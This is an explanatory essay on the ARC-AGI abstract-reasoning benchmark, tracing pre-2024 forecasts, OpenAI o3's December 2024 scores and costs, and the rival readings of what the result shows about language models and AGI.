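# How OpenAI's o3 overturned forecasts for the ARC-AGI benchmark

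## The benchmark and what people predicted about it before December 2024

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that tests whether a computer can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, introduced it as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People find most of the puzzles manageable. For five years AI systems did badly on them, including large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and were passing many other tests. Chollet took these results as evidence that bigger language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can pick up new skills efficiently, as people do.

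On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 75.7% of a hidden set of the puzzles, and 87.5% at a much more expensive setting. Chollet called the result "surprising and important" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Few people had made numerical or dated forecasts of such a score, and most who did expected it later. According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models had nearly saturated the benchmark by September 2026. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because its makers have released two harder successors.

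### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle opens with at least two demonstration pairs, typically three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that some unstated rule makes of it. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. Then comes a test input, and the solver has to build the matching output. Here is a miniature, invented for illustration, in which 0 stands for an empty cell:

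```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      2 0 7     0 0 0      0 4 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 7      6 0 0  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     5 3 0      0 0 1     2 0 1      0 8 0     ? ? ?
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid and stack on top of any cells already there. The answer, row by row, is 0 0 0, then 0 4 0, then 6 8 0. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and the solver gets two attempts at each test input. Real puzzles have bigger grids and less obvious rules, and each has its own rule.

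*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 puzzles. Anyone can download the 400 easier training puzzles and the 400 harder ones in the public evaluation set, so a language model may have seen them, along with their answers, in its training data. A semi-private set of 100 puzzles is for testing commercial models. These puzzles are unpublished, but testing sends them to the companies' servers, where they could leak. The last 100 form the private set, which the organisers keep for competition entries that run offline.

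The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, but they do assume what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together, that one thing can lie inside another, how to count, and what symmetry looks like. Children have this knowledge by about age four. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop run a competition on the benchmark through a non-profit, ARC Prize. It says the puzzles assume nothing more because, if a program contains specialised knowledge that a human test-taker lacks, its score measures how clever its developers were at putting that knowledge in.

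The usual figure for human performance, about 85%, is based on the easier puzzles. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested people on a sample of 40 puzzles, and the average participant solved 80%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) put that earlier result at 83.8% and noted that all 40 puzzles came from the training set. Its own test covered all 800 public puzzles, using 1,729 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, most of whom got five puzzles each. With three attempts per puzzle, average accuracy was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, the number AI systems get, the evaluation figure fell to 60.2%. About a quarter of the people working on evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing, so the true average could be between 52% and 65%.

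However, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one worker. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. A score of 85% on evaluation puzzles is therefore far above what a typical paid online worker achieves and somewhat below what a careful solver can achieve.

### Scores and prizes, 2020 to 2024

The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, tried combinations of simple grid operations by brute force until one fitted the demonstrations. It solved 20% of the private set. No entry based on deep learning, the method behind language models, got above 1%. Two more contests followed, and by the end of 2023 the record had risen to 33% or 34%, depending on the account. The table gives the main results before o3, mostly from the technical report by Chollet and colleagues.

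| When | System | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI), prompted directly | 0% | public evaluation |
| 2020 | Contest winner, brute-force search | 20% | private |
| 2023 | Best contest entry | 33–34% | private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI), prompted directly | 5% | semi-private |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), prompted directly | 14% | semi-private |
| 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI), prompted directly | 18% | semi-private |
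| November 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winner | 53.5% | private |
| November 2024 | MindsAI, top score but no prize | 55.5% | private |

Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize competition on 11 June 2024. The Grand Prize, $500,000 at the launch and $600,000 by the end of the year, would go to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Each entry had 12 hours to solve 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. It had to run on a single P100, a graphics processor far weaker than those used for the leading models. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4o and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. Winners also had to publish their code, and MindsAI, which had the top score, won nothing because it chose not to.

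ARC Prize (2024) defended the tight limits the day after the launch, arguing that Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency and that a brute-force search with unlimited computing power could pass for intelligence. In the same post, the organisers withdrew their launch claim that people averaged 85% on the evaluation puzzles, because researchers had so far tested people only on the easier training set. They called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary". They also opened a second leaderboard for closed models, with no Grand Prize and a limit of $10,000 in computing costs per entry, about a thousand times the competition's budget.

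Most of the progress in 2024 came from test-time training. A language model normally stays fixed after training, but with this method the team trains it a little further on variations of each new puzzle's own demonstrations before asking for an answer. Chollet and colleagues report that no system that used a fixed model to predict the output grid directly had passed 11%. They also concede a weakness in the benchmark. At least one entry from 2020 had solved each puzzle in a group making up 49% of the private set, and all the 2020 entries used some form of brute force, so nearly half the test had never needed much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

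### Chollet's case against language models

The 2019 paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. It distinguishes this from skill at a particular task, which a developer can raise to any level with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program, for example, plays extremely well but can't apply that skill to any other problem. A test of intelligence therefore has to limit prior knowledge and practice, which is why the benchmark relies only on core knowledge and requires every puzzle to be new.

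Chollet applied this to language models at length in June 2024, in the podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, where Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Knoop about the prize. He described a language model as a huge memory of small programs, patterns of reasoning absorbed from its training text. Given a problem, the model retrieves the program that fits and runs it on the new values. He said this is enough for school mathematics and looks like reasoning from outside, but the model cannot do program synthesis, his term for building a new program out of known pieces when nothing in memory fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, though the general method is no harder.

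On this view, a larger model trained on more data has a bigger store of programs, which makes it more skilled and useful but no more intelligent. Chollet told Patel that GPT-4 had a wider range of skills than its predecessors but the same degree of generalisation.

Patel suggested that the trouble might be perception, since models take in the grids as strings of digits, which people would find baffling too. If so, models trained on images from the start would cope. Chollet disagreed, saying that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that a model trained on a particular puzzle handles small variations of it without difficulty. He expected the question to be settled within months. Patel also objected that people need years of drill before they can do algebra, and nobody says they have merely memorised it. Chollet granted that people rely on memory much of the time and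 that reasoning needs stored pieces to work with, but he claimed that people can also do something else.

He thought a hybrid of program search and neural networks would work. Searching through possible programs can find a rule from only two or three examples, but the number of candidates explodes as programs get longer. Neural networks take masses of data to train but can then make good guesses quickly. He therefore suggested using a neural network to guide the search. "Something like this would solve ARC," he said. He also praised test-time training, which Jack Cole of MindsAI was then working on, and regarded it as a form of program synthesis. Without it, he said, the same model would score 1% or 2%. This narrows his thesis considerably to models that stay frozen while they answer. A language model inside a larger process of search or adaptation falls partly outside it.

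The disagreement in the interview that bears most directly on o3 was about how hard it would be to add slow, deliberate reasoning to a model. Patel described friends who agreed that scale alone was insufficient but thought this missing part would be fairly simple to add. They expected developers to reward a model for chains of reasoning that ended in right answers, and to have this working within a couple of years. Chollet's intuition was that deliberate reasoning was the hard part and memory the easy part.

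Early in the conversation, Patel asked what it would mean if the biggest model a year later got 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would do so, but he allowed that one trained on millions of similar puzzles might get there by memorising, and that the benchmark might have flaws. He said, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." When Patel later asked whether an 80% score would put AI on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test. His forecast is therefore easy to check as a number but much harder to check as a claim about intelligence, because a high score might show that he was wrong or only that the benchmark was flawed, depending on how the model was trained.

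Knoop was blunter, saying he did not expect anyone to win the Grand Prize in 2024 and that his prior was that ARC would "take years to solve." In a post the day after the launch, the organisers compared solving ARC to the discovery of the transformer, the network design underlying modern language models, and expected a solution to matter much more. At a minimum, they wrote, it would fix the unreliability that forces people to check what AI systems produce.

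### Greenblatt's reply

Within days, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a practical rejoinder. His *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) described six days' work with an ordinary commercial model. He had GPT-4o write Python programs and used the demonstrations to pick out the good ones.

In this method, GPT-4o receives the puzzle as an image and in several text versions, some of which mark connected shapes or list the cells that change. Guided by hand-written examples, it reasons step by step about the rule and then writes code for it. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle. It then receives the twelve most promising programs with their actual outputs and writes about 3,000 attempted repairs. The method chooses the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduce every demonstration.

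Greenblatt's method solved 50% of 100 puzzles chosen at random from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five percentage points. He allowed three answers per puzzle; with two, the score was 48%. When the organisers checked the method for their second leaderboard, it scored 42% on the full public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one. GPT-4o on its own scored 9% and 5%.

Greenblatt also found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the share of puzzles solved, and that the repair step then fixed about a fifth of those still unsolved. If *p* is the share solved before repair, the total is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). With the best prompt, 2,048 programs gave a *p* of 34%. He calculated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per puzzle if both patterns continued, an assumption he called dubious. By the same calculation,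 85% would require a *p* of about 81%, which means nearly sixteen further doublings, or about 110 million programs per puzzle. In their technical report, which they revised in January 2025, Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles.

Greenblatt also concluded that GPT-4o was learning from the demonstrations in a weak sense, even though nothing in the model had changed. His reason was that a few thousand random programs would never include the right one, but a few thousand from GPT-4o often did. He attributed many of the failures to other weaknesses. GPT-4o could not reliably read colours off a grid larger than 12 by 12, and its code contained many small mistakes. The argument counts against Chollet's stronger claims that models only retrieve what they have stored. It is a weaker objection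 to his positive proposal, because using a neural network to suggest programs and a search to test them is close to the hybrid Chollet had been recommending.

Greenblatt attached probabilities to two scenarios, both for the public evaluation set:

| Condition | Beats typical online workers | Reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers get a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o, and spend under $100 per puzzle when solving | 70% | 35% |
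| A next-generation model with much better vision uses Greenblatt's method, with minor adjustments | 60% | 30% |

He guessed that typical workers would score about 70%, a little above what LeGris and colleagues later measured. He also gave an 80% probability that the next generation of models would substantially raise scores. These estimates are conditional and don't include a date for reaching 85%. More generally, he expected ARC-AGI to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale", given suitable tools and prompting.

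### What the crowds expected

Forecasting sites add surprisingly little. The oldest relevant question set a much lower bar. On Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked in *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20%* whether AI would soon solve a fifth of a set of IQ-style puzzles that were new to it. The 92 forecasters gave a 99% chance to the outcome that occurred. The question does not name ARC, but its wording and dates match the 2020 contest.

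Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2024) was open from 14 June to 11 November, and 45 people forecast the result of that year's competition. Their final forecast gave a 94% chance of a score between 55% and 70%, and a 1% chance of 85% or more. The winner scored 53.5%, just below the favoured range. MindsAI's 55.5% fell within it, so the forecasters may have read the leaderboard correctly but overlooked the rule about publishing code. Eight people answered Metaculus' *Will conventional pre-LLM GOFAI* (2024), which asked whether older symbolic techniques would form part of the top system. They gave this a 58% chance, and the question resolved no.

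Only one surviving forecast predicts when any AI system would reach 85%. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on 24 July 2024 and had four forecasters. Their median answer was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from late June 2025 to early March 2028. A second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had eleven forecasters and a median of July 2025, but that median was recorded on 3 January 2025, two weeks after the o3 announcement, so it cannot count as a prediction.

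The prediction market Manifold, where people bet play money, attracted more interest. In Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* the price was 49% on 16 December 2024, with about 200 traders. The terms required a score of 85% on the private set, even if the organisers later changed the prize conditions. One optimistic trader, asked for reasons, replied "Vibes based for the most part", and mentioned that the puzzles looked easy and that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI. Because the prize excluded closed models and large computing budgets, the price was not a direct forecast of what a company like OpenAI could do with its own hardware.

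Greenblatt set up a Manifold market that did allow closed models, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, with a cost limit of roughly $10,000. One of the deadlines traders could bet on was 1 January 2025. Traders' prices for that date from before o3 do not seem to have survived, so the only recorded crowd forecast of what happened on 20 December comes from the four people on Metaculus.

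## What o3 scored, what it cost, and which predictions it beat

OpenAI announced o3 on the final day of "12 Days of OpenAI", its run of product launches in December 2024. The company had invited ARC Prize to test the model, and ARC Prize presented the scores at the event alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the organisers ran a preview version, o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles, at two settings that OpenAI chose.

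o3-preview worked through each puzzle 6 times at low compute and 1,024 times at high compute. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024) interpreted these as independent attempts from the same prompt, with the most common answer selected. The benchmark's limit of two answers per test input applies only to the answers a system submits, not to these internal attempts.

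| Puzzle set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

ARC Prize labels the runs by efficiency, so its "high-efficiency" run is the low-compute one. A score on 100 puzzles can include a fraction because some puzzles have more than one test input. o3-preview ran only on OpenAI's servers, so it could not be tested on the private set or be entered for the Grand Prize.

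On 18 December, the best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard for commercial models was 53.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% earlier in the year. The low-compute run also scored well above the typical online worker, who solved about 60% of the public evaluation puzzles in the study by LeGris and colleagues.

o3-preview's semi-private score of 87.5% leaves a little doubt about whether it cleared 85%. With only 100 puzzles, the score has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than its 2.5-point margin over the line. Mitchell argued that 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. The public score of 91.5% is well above 85% and comes from four times as many puzzles, but OpenAI's training data may have included those puzzles. At low compute, the public score was seven points higher than the semi-private one, which could be due to such exposure or to chance.

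Extra attempts raised o3-preview's score slowly. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024, or about 7.4 doublings, added 11.8 points to its semi-private score, which is 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt had measured about 3 points per doubling with GPT-4o, but from a much lower score, with more of the easy puzzles still unsolved. o3-preview needed about 170 times the computation to roughly halve its failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

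### What each puzzle cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it never had a price. ARC Prize instead counted the tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process and companies bill for, and multiplied them by the price of a similar OpenAI product. Since December 2025 it has used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. For the 100 semi-private puzzles, this gives:

- Low compute: 33.5 million tokens × $80 per million = $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle.
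- High compute: 5.7 billion tokens × $80 per million = $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the low-compute run cost about five times as much as a person and the high-compute run about 900 times as much.

The token counts have stayed the same, but the estimated costs have moved by a factor of ten as ARC Prize changed its mind about which product to compare:

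| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro price) | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro price) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The first two prices can be calculated from the cost of the low-compute run on the public puzzles, which used 111 million tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) recorded the original figure, $6,677, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* on the day of the announcement. ARC Prize had not yet given a cost for the high-compute runs, only that they used roughly 172 times the computation. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the public set. Based on token counts, the cost would be about half that, because the high-compute run used only 86 times as many tokens as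 the low-compute run.

In March 2025, ARC Prize decided that o1-pro, then a very expensive model, was a closer match for o3's cost. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the high-compute run had vanished from ARC Prize's leaderboard chart, which only included systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At the March price, even the low-compute run would have cost about $20,100 on the semi-private puzzles, twice the limit under which it had taken first place. The current price puts it back under that limit. ARC Prize's table still lists one March figure, $66,772 for the low-compute run on the public puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, that run cost $8,880.

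OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on the test, and retail prices are only a rough guide to that.

### Training on the puzzles, and the o3 that went on sale

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier puzzles. It gave no further details, and ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points the training added. Mitchell described the training as fine-tuning, a late round of training aimed at a particular kind of task. OpenAI staff have denied fine-tuning o3 for the benchmark, though the puzzles could still have been a small part of the model's general training.

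The rules allow developers to use the training set, which the organisers publish for that purpose. The best contest entries of 2024 also trained on large numbers of extra puzzles derived from it, so o3-preview had no special advantage over them. The comparison with GPT-4o's 5% is less even, because GPT-4o was a general-purpose model with no deliberate preparation for the test.

OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores on the semi-private set, with 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model often timed out and returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard because the unanswered puzzles tended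 to be ones the model had failed at lower settings.

Several changes could have contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 53%. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. It had also changed the underlying model, reduced the computation available to it, added image input and tuned it for chat and product use. Training on the puzzles cannot account for all of the progress since o1-preview, because in April the released o3 scored almost three times as high as o1-preview at the medium setting. ARC Prize had not tested a stronger publicly available model.

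Low-compute methods were also closer to o3 than their leaderboard scores suggested. In the December post, ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private set. That is higher than o3-preview's low-compute score, although o3-preview was tested on a different set of puzzles. No single entry had scored more than 55.5%, so the entries must have been solving different puzzles within the private set. ARC Prize took the 81%, along with o3's own score, as a sign that the benchmark was nearing saturation.

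### How quickly the cost fell

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and was the first model to pass 90%. *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) quoted ARC Prize's cost of $11.64 per puzzle for the run. ARC Prize compared this with about $4,500 for o3-preview at high compute and called it a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year.

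The comparison is accurate but makes the newer system look better than it should. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of research on the benchmark, that the saving "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning that the newer system ran far fewer attempts side by side. The published prices support this explanation. OpenAI charged $168 per million tokens of output from GPT-5.2 Pro, about twice the price now assumed for o3-preview. At that price, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 tokens. A single o3-preview attempt averaged about 56,000, and the high-compute run made 1,024 attempts per puzzle. The newer model was therefore cheaper to run because it needed little more text per puzzle than o3-preview had used on one attempt, even though each token was more expensive.

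The low-compute run is a fairer starting point, since most of the high-compute budget went toward only the last 12 points. From there, the cost per puzzle fell much less, from $27 to $11.64, but the score rose from 75.7% to 90.5%.

Costs soon fell below what ARC Prize had paid people. In a survey of work up to February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88 per puzzle and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at over 96% for $7.17. They still consider frontier models 20 to 40 times as expensive as human cognitive effort, a stricter standard than the price of hiring someone.

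By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5%. Much smaller models had also caught up with o3-preview. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 87.5% in August 2026, the same as o3-preview at high compute. The objection that o3's result was too expensive to matter was reasonable in December 2024, but it stayed reasonable for little more than a year.

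### How the forecasts did

The forecasts made before o3 had different targets, and several of them excluded a system like o3 altogether.

| Forecast | Target | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, four forecasters | Any AI system reaches 85% | Median of 8 July 2026 | Happened on 20 December 2024, about 18 months early |
| Chollet, June 2024 | A language model reaches 80% within a year | "Pretty skeptical" | Passed in six months, at high compute |
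| Knoop, June 2024 | Someone wins the Grand Prize in 2024 | Not expected | Correct |
| Knoop, June 2024 | ARC is solved | "Take years" | Wrong if cost is no object |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | The next generation of models substantially raises scores | 80% | Correct, if o3 counts as the next generation |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | 85% on the public set, under either of two conditions | 30% and 35% | Cannot be scored, as o3 met neither condition |
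| Good Judgment Open | Score of the 2024 competition winner | 94% chance of 55–70% | 53.5%; o3 was not eligible |
| Manifold, closed models allowed | 85% on the public set for roughly $10,000 by 1 January 2025 | No price survives from before o3 | Resolved no |
| Manifold, Grand Prize | 85% on the private set by the end of 2025 | 49% just before o3 | Prize unclaimed |

The Metaculus forecast is the clearest miss, because its terms had no cost limit and the site resolved it on o3's result. The forecasters had put a 25% chance on a date before 27 June 2025, and o3 arrived six months before that. But there were only four forecasters, so their error is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected.

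Chollet's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast is harder to score because he gave no probability and did not say which puzzle set he meant or how much computation he would allow. o3-preview passed his 80% mark on both sets at high compute, so his forecast was wrong if any amount of computation is allowed. At low compute, it passed on the public set but fell short on the semi-private one, which is the better test. If only publicly available models count, his forecast still looked sound for most of the year it covered. In April 2025, ten months after the interview, the strongest such model that ARC Prize had tested scored 53%.

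Greenblatt's market on closed models nearly resolved "yes" for 1 January 2025. o3-preview scored 91.5% on the public set, but Manifold resolved that date as "no", and a trader pointed out that the run was far over the cost limit. The low-compute run was within the limit at both the original and the current prices, but its score of 82.8% was a little over two points below the threshold. Traders later gave the next date, 1 January 2026, an 82% chance. GPT-5.2 Pro probably met the terms three weeks before that date, since 400 puzzles at $11.64 each would cost about $4,700, which is within the limit, although its score of 90.5% was not on the public set.

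Neither of Greenblatt's two scenarios for reaching 85%, a fine-tuned GPT-4o and a successor with much better vision, has been properly tested. o3-preview was a new model that took only text, and OpenAI did not use his method. It passed 85% with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, whereas GPT-4o would have needed roughly 110 million programs by his figures, though each attempt was much longer than one of those programs. At the current price, o3-preview's attempts cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles, while Chollet and colleagues had estimated several million dollars for GPT-4o.

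ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed, which points to "no" under the Manifold market's terms. The market price had already dropped to 12% by October. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence about what AI could do by December, because the models that had passed 85% elsewhere could not enter. The 2025 competition also used ARC-AGI-2, so teams could no longer win a prize on the old private set.

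## What the result showed: three readings and where they part

Both sides of the argument about language models said o3's score supported their view. Chollet considered o3 a new kind of system that had what earlier models lacked, while people who had expected scaling to work considered it a language model with more training and more computation for each answer. Sceptics accepted the score but doubted that it measured intelligence.

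### Chollet's reading: a new kind of system

Chollet took the result seriously despite its cost and OpenAI's use of some of the puzzles in training. In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to new tasks, which he thought no GPT model could do. He credited the model's architecture rather than its size, writing that "architecture is everything". OpenAI's systems had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and he thought no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to o3's level.

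In June he had said that language models could not do program synthesis. He now argued that o3 could, because its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) acts as a program. The model writes steps in plain language for each puzzle and then carries them out.

Chollet also guessed that o3 finds a good chain by searching through many candidates while answering, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero explores a tree of possible moves, and that a second model judges which candidates look promising. He called this speculation, but by the end of the post he stated as fact that o3 worked by "LLM-guided natural language program search". He saw weaknesses in such a system. He thought the judging model might go wrong on unfamiliar problems, because English sentences can't be run like code. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts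 had labelled, whereas AlphaZero had taught itself.

The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a plainer account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reported that he described the company's reasoning models as still "just" large language models. OpenAI had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens the chains of thought that lead to correct answers. McAleese attributed o3's lead over its predecessor, o1, to more of this training.

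The published costs fit that account. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert divided a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle by o1's price and got 80 million tokens. That is far more than a model could write in one chain, which had encouraged talk of an elaborate search. But o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, so each attempt averaged only about 78,000 tokens. Making separate attempts and choosing the most common answer would therefore explain the full cost. Lambert found no evidence for tree search "other than hearsay". He had already argued, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, that any searching happens during training, as the model tries out ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

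Lambert's arithmetic shows that tree search is unnecessary, but it can't rule it out. ARC Prize still treated the mechanism as unknown in April 2025. Other models that wrote a single chain of thought had levelled off at around 30%, while the released o3 had scored 53%, so the organisers wondered whether OpenAI had added a cleverer form of sampling.

If McAleese is right, the main change was in how OpenAI trained the model, so "architecture is everything" is a poor description of what happened. Chollet's broader claim fits better, because a model can compose a new procedure within one long chain of thought, without a search tree or a second model to judge it.

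Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected people to go on inventing tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when that becomes impossible. A year later, in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. They ranked the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought reasoning with the invention of the transformer, roughly the importance that the organisers had promised in June 2024 a solution to ARC would have. But they maintained that AGI had not arrived, and they now stressed a different limit. They argued that these models reason reliably only where their training data covers the field and something can check the answers, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge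 in the same way.

### The scaling reading

On one reading, OpenAI had found something new to scale, and scaling worked again. Greenblatt had expected that scaling would beat the benchmark, with help from tools and prompting. He did not mean pretraining alone, since his scenario of three engineers improving GPT-4o, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, explicitly allowed them to use reinforcement learning. o3 followed o1 by about three months, and Lambert thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up o1's design and training method. He also suspected that the underlying model was larger.

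Patel had raised almost the same possibility with Chollet in June 2024, suggesting that developers would add deliberate reasoning to scaled-up models without much trouble, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Chollet rejected the idea that this was a technical detail, saying "It is everything" and "It is the important part."

Six months later both men had some claim to be right. The missing part mattered as much as Chollet had said, since OpenAI's models scored 5% without it and passed 85% with it. But it was also quick to add, as Patel's friends had predicted and Chollet had doubted. Supporters of scaling can add that the new training needed a capable model to start from. Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that models had been scaled up because they "weren't smart enough" for an earlier kind of reinforcement learning based on human feedback. If the same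 holds for reasoning, years of pretraining made o3 possible even though they barely raised the ARC score.

### The sceptical reading

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the puzzles have a structure that rewards mass trial and error. Both work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They point out that a fairly small set of basic operations, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring an object, can express the core knowledge behind every rule. Solving a puzzle then means finding the right combination of operations. A solver can also test each combination on the demonstrations before submitting an answer, so it can make a great many wrong guesses without penalty.

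Most problems outside the benchmark allow less trial and error. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a corner. People also often have to work out how to frame a problem before they can look for solutions, whereas ARC supplies the framing. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3's score came not from intelligence but from knowledge and computing power, which together allowed it to search a known space effectively.

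Their point about the benchmark is strong, and the brute-force programs of 2020 support it. They are less convincing about o3, because their evidence for how it works is largely Chollet's description of a vast search, which Lambert disputes. o3-preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, too few to count as mass trial and error unless a great deal of searching happens within each chain of thought. The criticism fits Greenblatt's GPT-4o method much better, because that method wrote thousands of programs and tested them on the demonstrations.

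A different worry is that models reach correct answers by rules nobody intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave 480 test grids to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as text and once as images, and asked each model for both the output grid and the rule. They then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, merely happened to fit the demonstrations, or failed to fit them. For comparison, they used answers from an earlier study in which paid online participants worked from images.

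The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort, with the models free to write and run Python code. Everyone had one attempt.

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% (text) |
| People | not tested | 73% | 91.1% of classifiable rules (images) |

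Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the rarest digits and took the second smallest, which gave the right answer by luck. In another, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and deleted the first two, which worked on the demonstrations but failed on the test. People working from images never see these numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

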